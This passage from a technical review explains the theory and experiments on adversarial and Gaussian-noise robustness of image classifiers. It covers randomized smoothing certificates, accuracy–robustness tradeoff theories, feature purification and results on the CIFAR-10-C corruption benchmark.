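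The theorem bounds the distance from a typical noisy image to the nearest error. It doesn't bound that distance for the clean image, which is itself 13.9 from a typical noisy image. Suppose a network is correct everywhere within 14.27 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ = 0.25, about 1% of noisy copies land farther away than that, so the error rate is about 1%. A typical noisy copy is then 0.41 from an error, which satisfies the theorem, while the clean image is 14.27 from the nearest one. The evidence that real networks have errors close to clean images comes from the PGD searches, not from this theorem.

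Still, the theorem implies that a network can't be robust around noisy images unless it makes very few errors on them, which is hard to achieve. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 and tested it on the same kind of noise. For about 40% of test images, it still misclassified at least 0.1% of the noisy copies. By the formula, at least half of each such image's noisy copies lie within an L2 distance of 0.31 from an error.

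They also estimated the median distances directly for five networks and found them already close to the limit, so better training could increase them much only by lowering the error rate in noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also lowered this error rate, raising the average σ at which it reached 1%.

The connection also suggests measuring accuracy in noise as a quick check for gradient masking, since this requires no gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check can also reject a defence that works against its intended attack, as the MNIST network shows.

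### From few errors in noise to a guarantee

Cohen and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction. Suppose that, under noise around x, the base classifier gives class A with probability p_A and gives no other class with probability above p_B. Then the smoothed classifier answers A for every perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.37. In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the remaining probability goes to the runner-up class, so p_B = 1 − p_A. The formula then simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives 0.32 for p_A = 0.9 and 0.58 for p_A = 0.99. The second value equals the distance to a flat boundary with 1% error.

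The proof explains why the two numbers agree. Take two classes and fix a perturbation δ. We know only that the base classifier answers A with probability p_A under noise around x, and we want the lowest probability of A that is possible under noise around x + δ. The worst base classifier answers A at the points that are most typical of the noise around x and least typical of the noise around x + δ. At a point t, the ratio of the two densities is

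$$\frac{\text{density around } x+\delta}{\text{density around } x}=\exp\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(t-x)-\|\delta\|_2^2/2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The ratio of the shifted to the unshifted noise density at a point t depends only on how far t lies along δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and outputs A up to that boundary and B beyond it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, makes this argument rigorous. For this classifier, the probability of A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). If p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the probability of A to 63%, and one of length 0.6 lowers it to 47%.

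Salman and colleagues derived the same radius by showing that a perturbation δ changes Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ. To close the gap between A and the runner-up, an attacker can lower A's value and raise the runner-up's by up to this amount. Each has to cover only half the gap, which accounts for the factor ½ in the formula. The Φ⁻¹ transform matters because their simpler bound, on the slope of the untransformed probability, never certifies a radius above 0.63σ (0.16 for σ = 0.25), even if the base classifier answers A on all the noise.

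The guarantee is tight because, for any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues can construct a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its prediction. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) points out that this tightness assumes we know only the base classifier's prediction probabilities under one noise distribution. Also knowing them under a different distribution could justify a larger radius.

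The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25, the largest radius this procedure can certify is therefore about 0.95. Certifying larger perturbations requires either far more samples or a larger σ, which makes the images harder to classify.

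High-resolution images tolerate more noise, which helps because R grows with σ and doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels. For instance, averaging each 4×4 block of a 224×224 image gives a 56×56 image with a quarter of the noise per pixel.

None of this protects the base classifier itself, which can be correct on 99% of noisy copies and still misclassify the clean image.

### What noise and the attack add to a linear model's loss

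So far the network has been fixed. To see how each perturbation changes what a model learns, take a linear model with prediction w·x, squared error, and residual r = y − w·x. Noise shifts the prediction by σw·z, which averages zero and has variance σ²‖w‖². The average loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(r-\sigma\,w\cdot z)^2\big]=r^2+\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

An attacker with budget ε can shift the prediction by at most ε‖w‖, by moving the input along w, and picks the sign that makes the error larger:

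$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}(r-w\cdot\delta)^2=\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2=r^2+2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_2+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves this identity for general norms and extends it to other convex losses. When the model fits a point exactly (r = 0), noise with σ = 0.5 adds as much to the loss as an attack with ε = 0.5, even though the noise vector is far longer.

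The same algebra covers combinations of the two. The table uses ‖w‖ = 2, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5.

| Perturbation | Loss if r = 0 | Loss if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.09 |
| Noise | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| L2 attack | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| Attack on the clean input, then noise | 1.25 | 1.94 |
| Noise, then an attack on the noisy input | 2.05 | 2.28 |

Adding noise after the attack adds σ²‖w‖² to the loss. Adding it before the attack gives a higher loss, because the attacker can push the prediction further in the direction the noise has already moved it. The order of the steps therefore matters even for a linear model, and it is the difference between PGD+noise and SmoothAdv with one noise sample. If the attacker must choose one perturbation for many noise draws, it can't exploit any single draw, and the values fall back to 1.25 and 1.94.

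Noise alone gives ridge regression, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the squared error. The attack's penalty also contains the cross term 2ε|r|‖w‖, where r is the residual, so it behaves differently from ridge at both small and large ε. Consider a single training point with ‖x‖ = 1 and y = 1, and weights w = ax. The noisy loss is (1 − a)² + σ²a², with its minimum at a = 1/(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.5, training shrinks a from 1 to 0.8. The attacked loss is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². For any ε below 1, its minimum stays at a = 1, because lowering a increases |1 − a| by more than it reduces ε|a|. For ε above 1, the minimum jumps to a = 0.

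Ribeiro and colleagues prove general versions of both effects. If a linear model has more parameters than data points, and the data points are linearly independent, then below a threshold budget adversarial training finds the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. Ridge regression only approaches that solution as its penalty goes to zero. Above a second threshold, adversarial training sets all the weights to zero, which ridge regression never quite does. Between these extremes the two methods can produce very similar coefficients, as they did over much of the range on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each.

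For classification with labels ±1, the attack subtracts ε‖w‖ from the margin y(w·x) inside the loss function. Examples the model classifies correctly by a wide margin contribute little to the penalty, whereas in regression every example contributes.

### Several outputs and the shape of a representation

A representation has many outputs, so a matrix J takes the place of w. Its singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … measure how strongly J stretches the input along a set of perpendicular directions. If the model fits a point exactly, the two penalties on the squared error are

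$$\text{noise: }\;\sigma^2\big(s_1^2+s_2^2+\dots\big)\qquad\qquad\text{attack: }\;\varepsilon^2 s_1^2$$

Noise spreads over all directions and so penalises every singular value. The attacker puts the whole budget into the direction that J stretches most. (If the residual isn't zero, the attacker also takes its direction into account, so the other singular values have some influence.)

A map with singular values 3, 0 and 0 has a noise penalty of 9σ² and an attack penalty of 9ε². For a map with singular values 2, 2 and 2, the penalties are 12σ² and 4ε². All else being equal, training with noise therefore favours a representation with little total sensitivity, even if one direction accounts for all of it, while training against the attack favours one that spreads its sensitivity over many directions so that none dominates.

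Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved a version of this for deep networks with ReLU units. Such a network is exactly linear within each region where the same units are active, and its matrix there is the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input. Their theorem assumes that the whole ε-ball lies inside one region, that PGD takes very large steps before each projection, and that the attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs. Under these conditions, L2 PGD is the same as the power method, a standard algorithm for finding a matrix's largest singular value, and adversarial training is the same as penalising the Jacobian's largest singular value at each training image.

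The number of attack steps matters because each step, as in the power method, multiplies the perturbation's components by the squares of their singular values. If these values are 3 and 1 and the components start out equal, their ratio is 9 to 1 after one step and 81 to 1 after two. When the largest singular values are close together, one step separates their components much less. Roth and colleagues use this to explain why training on single-step attacks doesn't protect well against attacks with many steps. They also expected a penalty on all the singular values to protect less well than a penalty on the largest.

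Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the main prediction. In a seven-layer network, adversarial perturbations lined up strongly with the directions of the largest singular values. Adversarial training clearly lowered the singular values of the map from the image to the last hidden layer. Directly penalising the largest singular value at each training image made networks as robust as adversarial training did. Penalising each layer's weight matrix, without regard to the data, barely helped.

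### Where the linear picture stops holding

The theorem's assumption that the ball fits inside one linear region is stricter than necessary. Roth and colleagues found that, after adversarial training, the Jacobian at an image still gave a good approximation of the network up to roughly the training budget, even in adversarial directions. The normally trained network was much less linear. Adversarial training therefore helps make the theory applicable, but it did not enlarge the linear regions around random inputs far from the data.

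Noise with σ = 0.25 goes far beyond that range. A network may stay linear over longer distances in random directions than in adversarial ones, but at this noise level the formula σ²(s₁² + s₂² + …) is at best a rough approximation.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that a network can behave clearly differently from a linear model even at σ = 0.05. They trained a CIFAR-10 network only on images with that much noise, then measured its loss on 1,000 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. For a linear model, the average loss r² + σ²‖w‖² is always lowest with no noise. This network's loss was lowest at a σ just below 0.05 and higher on clean images, which they call σ-overfitting. Noise with σ = 0.05 lies close to a sphere of radius 2.8 around each image, and a low average loss on that sphere does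 not guarantee a low loss inside it. A network trained with L2 attacks of budget 0.1 did not show the effect, and adding noise to only half of each training batch largely removed it.

They also tested whether an older theoretical link explains how the two methods work at practical strengths. For small enough σ and ε, Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both act like a penalty on the gradient of the loss, a result they credit to a 1995 paper by Bishop. Penalising the gradient directly helped only a little on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, even after they tuned the penalty's strength, so the larger gains from noise and adversarial training must depend partly on how the network responds to perturbations too large for the theory to cover.

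## Theory of why robustness can cost accuracy and change the features learned

Networks trained to resist attacks usually classify fewer clean images correctly, and theorists disagree about whether this is unavoidable. Some blame the data itself, and others blame the amount of data, the training method or the definition of robustness. Other theorems describe how adversarial training changes the weights of small networks, and most of them imply little or no loss of accuracy.

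### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In its example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. We take p = 0.95, η = 3/√d and d = 10,000.

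Each weak feature has mean 0.03y, so its sign matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%. The strong feature alone is correct 95% of the time, so ordinary training relies mainly on the weak ones.

An L∞ attacker with budget 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls to 0.1%. The same budget can only shrink the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only that sign is still 95% accurate.

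Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p), which is 19δ here. To see why, suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. The strong feature contradicts the weak ones on about 5% of inputs, and the classifier can get at most a fifth of those wrong, since its errors add up to 1% of all inputs. So it predicts the class indicated by the weak features on at least 80% of contradictory inputs. The attack makes each of the 95% of inputs with a correct strong feature look exactly like a contradictory input from the other class. The classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, but now they indicate the wrong class. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of the 95% correctly, which is 19% of all inputs.

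The limit applies to every classifier, so more data can't remove it. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that when the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training of a linear support vector machine gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both.

### The same example with an L2 budget

The argument changes under L2, because an L2 budget limits the total length of the perturbation. Cancelling all the weak features takes a perturbation of length η√d = 3, and reversing them takes one of length 6. The strong feature is an easier target, because cancelling it takes a perturbation of length only 1.

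The number of weak features also stops mattering. Their noise is equally strong in every direction, so we can rotate the coordinates so that one has mean 3y and standard deviation 1 and the other d − 1 contain only noise. Rotation doesn't change L2 lengths. The averaging classifier uses this one informative coordinate, and its robust accuracy is Φ(3 − ε).

| L2 budget ε | Weak features only | Strong feature only, values ±1 | Strong feature only, values ±7 |
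|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 95% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0% | 95% |

When the strong feature keeps its original values of ±1, the weak features are at least as good at every budget. The strong feature needs an amplitude above about 1.36 to outperform them at even one budget. The full theorem requires an amplitude above 6, so that the attacker can reverse the weak features without cancelling the strong one.

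Shrinking the weak features has the same effect as enlarging the strong one. Dividing their means and noise by ten gives the informative coordinate a mean of 0.3y and a standard deviation of 0.1. It is still 99.9% accurate on clean inputs, but an L2 attack with ε = 0.5 reduces its accuracy to 2.3%, while the strong feature at ±1 remains 95% accurate. However, a pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels isn't fragile under L2 attacks if its total L2 norm is large.

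Gaussian noise also reduces the accuracy of the same kind of feature, though less severely. Adding noise with σ = 0.25 to the shrunken features raises their standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.27 and lowers their accuracy to 87%, while the unshrunken weak features keep an accuracy of 99.8%. Gaussian augmentation should therefore also push a network towards features with large amplitudes, but the small ones should remain useful.

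The theory assumes that real images contain predictive patterns small enough for the attacker to reverse, and that no other features can replace them. Tsipras and colleagues found some support for it in networks they trained against L2 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there was little training data, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when there was more. It would count against the theory if the gap in clean accuracy closed as the training set kept growing.

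### Errors near the boundary

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) starts by splitting robust error into clean error plus boundary error, which can be done for any data. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. In the ResNet-50 networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested, adversarial training reduced boundary error, as measured with the attack they used, by about 53 percentage points and raised clean error by 18 points.

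We can't tell from the identity whether those 18 points were necessary. Zhang and colleagues show that a tradeoff can be unavoidable, using an example in which inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the label alternates on successive intervals of width ε. The perfect classifier has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% clean error and 50% robust error, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

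They turn the decomposition into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the model's score, whose sign is the predicted class, and φ is a loss that is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term penalizes errors on clean inputs. In the second, the attacker searches near x for a point where the model's prediction differs from its prediction at x, regardless of the true label. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the interval example, a very large λ leads to the classifier with perfect clean accuracy, and a very small λ leads to the constant classifier.

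Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of objective bounds the robust error, and that the bound is tight for some data distributions. Only experiments can show whether image data behave like those distributions. The interval example works only if opposite classes touch.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes in image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the smallest L∞ distance between two training images from different classes was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. The street-number dataset SVHN and an ImageNet subset were also well separated once they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

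If the classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of length up to r by assigning each input to the class with the nearest member. An unperturbed input lies at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A perturbation of length up to r changes each distance by at most r, so no other class can become closer than the input's own.

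The proof works for any distance, including L2, but Yang and colleagues measured only L∞. Two images that differ by 0.212 in L∞ differ by at least 0.212 in L2, which doesn't guarantee the separation of 1.0 that an L2 budget of 0.5 requires. The real L2 distances are probably much larger, since different photographs rarely differ in just a few pixels, but confirming this would require measuring them. If two clearly labelled images of different classes were less than 1.0 apart in L2, the argument would not hold for them.

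A larger problem is that the existence of an accurate, robust classifier doesn't mean training will find it. The ideal classifier needs every possible image in each class, and the nearest training image is a poor substitute. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the classes separated in a finite sample doesn't prove that the underlying distributions are separated. They attribute the lost accuracy to current training methods, in particular poor generalisation (much higher accuracy on training images than on test images).

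Their CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation well. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about ten points on test images and hardly at all on training images. On the ImageNet subset, though, about half of the three-point loss also appeared on the training images. A small network trained with TRADES on MNIST lost more than 1.5 points despite having no generalisation gap, while a larger network trained the same way lost nothing. Limited capacity therefore seems to be another cause, at least for small networks.

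Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the generalisation gaps. It improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when combined with TRADES. It also raised clean accuracy with ordinary adversarial training but slightly lowered robust accuracy, so better generalisation on clean images didn't always make the network more robust.

### Too little data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) attributes the tradeoff to finite data. It studies linear regression without label noise, where the true weights give zero error on both clean and perturbed inputs. Even then, adding correctly labelled training points can increase the error on clean inputs.

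Suppose there are three weights, with true values (1, 0, 1), and one training point, (0, 0, 1). Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, which here are (0, 0, 1). If we add the point (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is 1, the smallest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, 1). This moves the first weight closer to its true value and the second further away.

The added point's effect on test error depends on how much the inputs vary along each coordinate. If the variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 10 along the second, the squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × (1 + 10) = 2.75. If both variances are 1, it falls to 0.5. The added point does harm in the first case because the rule for choosing among solutions doesn't account for how much the inputs vary in each direction. Enough additional points would determine all the weights and remove the problem.

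The account predicts that the gap in clean accuracy shrinks with more data, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 with L∞ attacks. The L2 results from Tsipras and colleagues seem to show the opposite. Both could be right over different ranges. Raghunathan and colleagues mention concurrent work by Min and co-authors in which, for small perturbations, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. For perturbations large enough to change the true answer, the gap persists. An experiment with far more labelled images and a fixed L2 budget would help show which case applies.

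The finite-data account also suggests a remedy, robust self-training. An ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains robustly on all of them. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in the linear setting with unlimited unlabelled data, this gives a clean error no higher than that of ordinary training and a robust error equal to the clean error. On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, robust self-training raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training under L∞ attacks from 87.3% to 91.8%. Ordinary self-training with the same images reached 96.4%, which left a gap of 4.6 percentage points.

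### A definition that favours over-smoothing

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the usual definition of robust error creates the conflict between robustness and accuracy. This error compares the model's output at a perturbed point x′ with the true label probabilities at the original point x. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.7 at x and 0.3 at x′. The output at x′ that minimises the error is then 0.7 when x′ is a perturbation of x, but 0.3 when x′ is itself the original point. A model that outputs the true probabilities everywhere therefore doesn't minimise the error overall. The model that does gives compromise outputs that are smoother than the true probabilities.

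Their alternative, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares the output at x′ with the true probabilities at x′. The true probabilities are then the best solution, and the conflict disappears by construction. Nobody knows these probabilities for real images, so SCORE can't be computed directly. When a proper distance measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, Pang and colleagues prove that

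$$|R-C|\;\le\;R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R+C$$

where R is the usual robust error and C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering R helps at first. Once R falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower bound on SCORE. In a one-dimensional simulation with C of about 0.12, SCORE did start to rise at roughly that point.

If the true label never changes within the budget, C is zero and the two definitions agree. The account therefore conflicts with that of Yang and colleagues, because the new definition makes no difference when classes are well separated and labels are certain. One could test this by asking many people to label clean and perturbed versions of the same images. If their answers had the same distribution, the definition couldn't explain much of the lost accuracy. Pang and colleagues also report better benchmark results after replacing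 the usual loss with squared error, but that change could help for other reasons.

### Feature purification

The theories so far take the available features as given or don't cover them. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) analyzes how a two-layer ReLU network learns its features. Each input is noise plus a sparse combination of d perpendicular patterns M₁, …, M_d, with about k patterns present and k much smaller than d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths.

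They prove that ordinary training gives many neurons weights of roughly this form, up to constants:

$$w\;\approx\;M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j}w^\star_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The first term is a pure feature. The sum is a "dense mixture" containing a small amount of every other pattern, weighted by that pattern's true effect w* on the label. Gradient descent adds this mixture even when the network doesn't need it, because the mixture's direction correlates slightly with the label at every step. Even if the network starts from pure features, further ordinary training adds the mixture again.

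With d = 10,000, k = 25 and all constants set to 1, an ordinary input has length about 1 and changes the mixture's contribution to a neuron by only about 0.0025, because its 25 patterns have mixed signs. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture changes that contribution by 0.025, ten times as much, and shifts every active neuron in the same harmful direction. With one neuron per pattern, the steepest slope of the network's output is 5 for pure features and about 8 when the mixture is included.

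Random noise does little to remove the mixtures. With the same numbers, Gaussian noise of length 1 points in a random direction and changes the mixture's contribution by about 0.0025, no more than an ordinary input does. In Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis, the noise in the training data can be longer than the signal, yet ordinary training still produces networks with almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited examples. Adversarial training finds the harmful direction, so removing the mixtures lowers the training loss.

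In the theorem for L2 attacks, adversarial training after ordinary training brings the robust error close to zero while changing the weights by only a small fraction of their size. The adversarial training needs only a single-step gradient attack, and the resulting network withstands every perturbation within the budget, which must be slightly below 1/√k. Ordinary networks fail at a somewhat smaller budget, but the proven gap between the two budgets grows slowly with k, so it could be modest at realistic sizes.

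Three predictions follow for trained networks:

- Each neuron's weights should point in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training. Allen-Zhu and Li report this for most neurons in two image networks trained against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Both the theorem and the comparison start adversarial training from ordinarily trained weights, however, which makes similar weights more likely.
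- Attacks on ordinary networks should spread over many patterns, and attacks on adversarially trained networks should be sparser and look more like real image content.
- Attacks should transfer between separately trained networks, because the dense direction depends on the data and not on the random starting weights.

In this model the robust network also minimises the clean loss, so clean accuracy should barely fall. Feature purification therefore explains why ordinary training gives fragile networks, but not why robust networks lose accuracy on real images. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that simpler models, such as low-degree polynomials, can't be robust at comparable L∞ budgets even when a linear classifier separates the clean data perfectly. They attribute this to the ability of ReLU units to ignore weak signals, which a linear model can't do.

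### Purified neurons in pre-training

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same data model and a one-step L2 attack. It compares the best possible networks instead of following gradient descent, so its result doesn't depend on a particular training algorithm. Each neuron passes on its input only if that input exceeds a threshold, and can combine up to m patterns.

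Robustness in this model depends on how many patterns the attacker can alter. If every neuron encodes one pattern, the neurons for absent patterns stay off, and the attacker can alter only the k patterns that are present. A neuron that encodes several patterns switches on when any one of them is present, which lets the attacker alter the others too. With d = 10,000, k = 25 and equal weights of 1, the output's sensitivity to an L2 attack is √25 = 5 when each neuron encodes one pattern. If each neuron combines four patterns, the attacker can alter about 100, and the sensitivity doubles to 10. If every neuron were active, the sensitivity would be √10,000 = 100.

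Xing and colleagues prove that many networks come close to the lowest clean loss, whether their neurons each encode one pattern or a mix of several, but that only networks in which almost every neuron encodes a single pattern come close to the lowest adversarial loss. The clean loss of these single-pattern networks can exceed the minimum by an amount proportional to ε√k, which is small for the budgets the theory covers. After adversarial training, individual neurons should therefore respond to fewer distinct features, which is a more specific prediction than Allen-Zhu and Li's.

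The result extends to contrastive learning, where a network learns without class labels to tell whether two inputs show the same object. Pairs that show different objects provide almost all of the pressure towards pure neurons. Xing and colleagues conclude that if pre-training has fully purified the neurons, ordinary training on a later task is enough to make the final classifier robust. Their proofs assume many more neurons than patterns, so a shortage of neurons does not cause the mixing they describe.

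### Dropping small features altogether

Elimadi argues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features entirely, whereas purification leaves every feature in place. Elimadi's distinction between feature types draws on a theoretical paper by Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li, in which robust features have larger amplitudes and non-robust ones are more numerous. The L2 version of the Tsipras example requires the same condition.

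Elimadi's argument, described as conceptual rather than a formal derivation, concerns toy networks that reconstruct their own input. If an attack corrupts a small feature, reconstructing that feature adds more to the loss than leaving it out. The linear model with one training point behaved similarly. The attack either left its weights unchanged or set them to zero, while noise only shrank them. By the same calculation, a network that reconstructs a single feature of value a should keep it in full if a is larger than the L2 budget ε and drop it if a is smaller. Gaussian noise shrinks the feature to a fraction a²/(a² + σ²) of its strength. For σ = 0.25, a feature with a = 1 keeps 94% and one with a = 0.2 keeps 39%.

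In a real network, features share both the attacker's budget and the available dimensions, so the cut-off won't be this sharp. The calculation still suggests a way to tell the theories apart. If dropping is the main effect, adversarial training should make some features undetectable in the representation, while Gaussian augmentation should mostly weaken them. If purification is the main effect, nearly all the features should remain, but each neuron should respond less to features other than its main one.

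## Tests on ordinary image corruptions

Researchers have compared noise-trained and adversarially trained networks on ordinary image corruptions such as blur, fog, low contrast and compression. Two such studies ranked the methods in opposite orders. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the attack budget, how noise was added during training, and how many noise corruptions were included in the average score.

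### The test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the usual test sets. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet's validation images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10. There are four categories:

- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse)
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
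- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression)

The set leaves out some common changes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it has no occlusions, translations or rotations.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, because the aim is to measure how well a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. Gaussian augmentation conflicts with this advice, since Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions and training on it also helps with the other two kinds of noise.

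Most of these corruptions are far larger than any attack budget. Kireev and colleagues found that their average L2 length on CIFAR-10-C ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightness change. Length predicts difficulty poorly, though. Fog and brightness changes have similar lengths, but fog causes many more errors.

### Two studies with opposite rankings

Ford and colleagues compared three Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10-C in 2019. The first was trained normally, and the second was trained with Gaussian noise, with σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.1 for each image. The third was the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released, which used an L∞ budget of 8/255.

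In 2021, Kireev and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with single-step L2 attacks or with noise of a fixed σ. They tried a range of strengths for each method and kept the strength that gave the best accuracy on the corruptions. The best L2 budget was 0.1. The best σ was 0.05 with noise on every training image, and 0.1 with noise on half of them.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The category averages and the last column follow by arithmetic from the published results for each corruption.

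| | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All | All except noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ford and colleagues** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 58.5 | 74.6 | 89.2 | 82.1 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 88.1 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| L∞ adversarial training | 77.8 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| **Kireev and colleagues** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 52.9 | 74.8 | 86.3 | 79.2 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
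| Gaussian noise on all images | 84.6 | 75.7 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 83.9 |
| L2 adversarial training | 81.6 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 |

Ford and colleagues found that Gaussian augmentation did better overall than adversarial training, but only by 0.3 percentage points. Adversarial training did better on every kind of blur. Both methods did badly in severe fog and at very low contrast. On the strongest contrast change, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, the adversarially trained one 55.3% and the noise-trained one 19.4%. In the densest fog, the figures were 76.6%, 44.2% and 38.0%.

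Kireev and colleagues found that L2 adversarial training was 2.9 points more accurate than training with Gaussian noise on all images. They report that, of the methods compared at that point, only L2 training helped in every category of corruption, while noise on all images lowered accuracy on digital and weather corruptions. Their results for single corruptions don't fully support the claim about L2 training, since they put it half a point below ordinary training on weather. L2 training also lowered accuracy in fog from 88.5% to 77.5% and on contrast changes from 76.4% to 63.5%. Both methods therefore lowered accuracy on fog and contrast in both studies.

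### What explains the disagreement

Including noise corruptions in the average favours Gaussian augmentation. Ford and colleagues left out Gaussian noise for this reason, but kept shot, impulse and speckle noise, which are similar to it. Without any noise corruptions, adversarial training does better than adding Gaussian noise to every training image, by more than two points in the first study and more than four in the second. Adding noise to every image then does slightly worse than ordinary training in both studies.

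The attack budget matters just as much. Kireev and colleagues tested L2 budgets from 0.01 to 1.0. The table shows percent accuracy for some of them.

| L2 training budget ε | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
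| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |

With ε = 0.5, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, L2 training scored lower than noise training on all images (79.4% against 80.5%), so the ranking of the two methods depends on the budget. The choice of norm mattered much less than the budget. The best L∞ budget, 1/255, gave 82.7%, less than a point below the best L2 result. An L∞ budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

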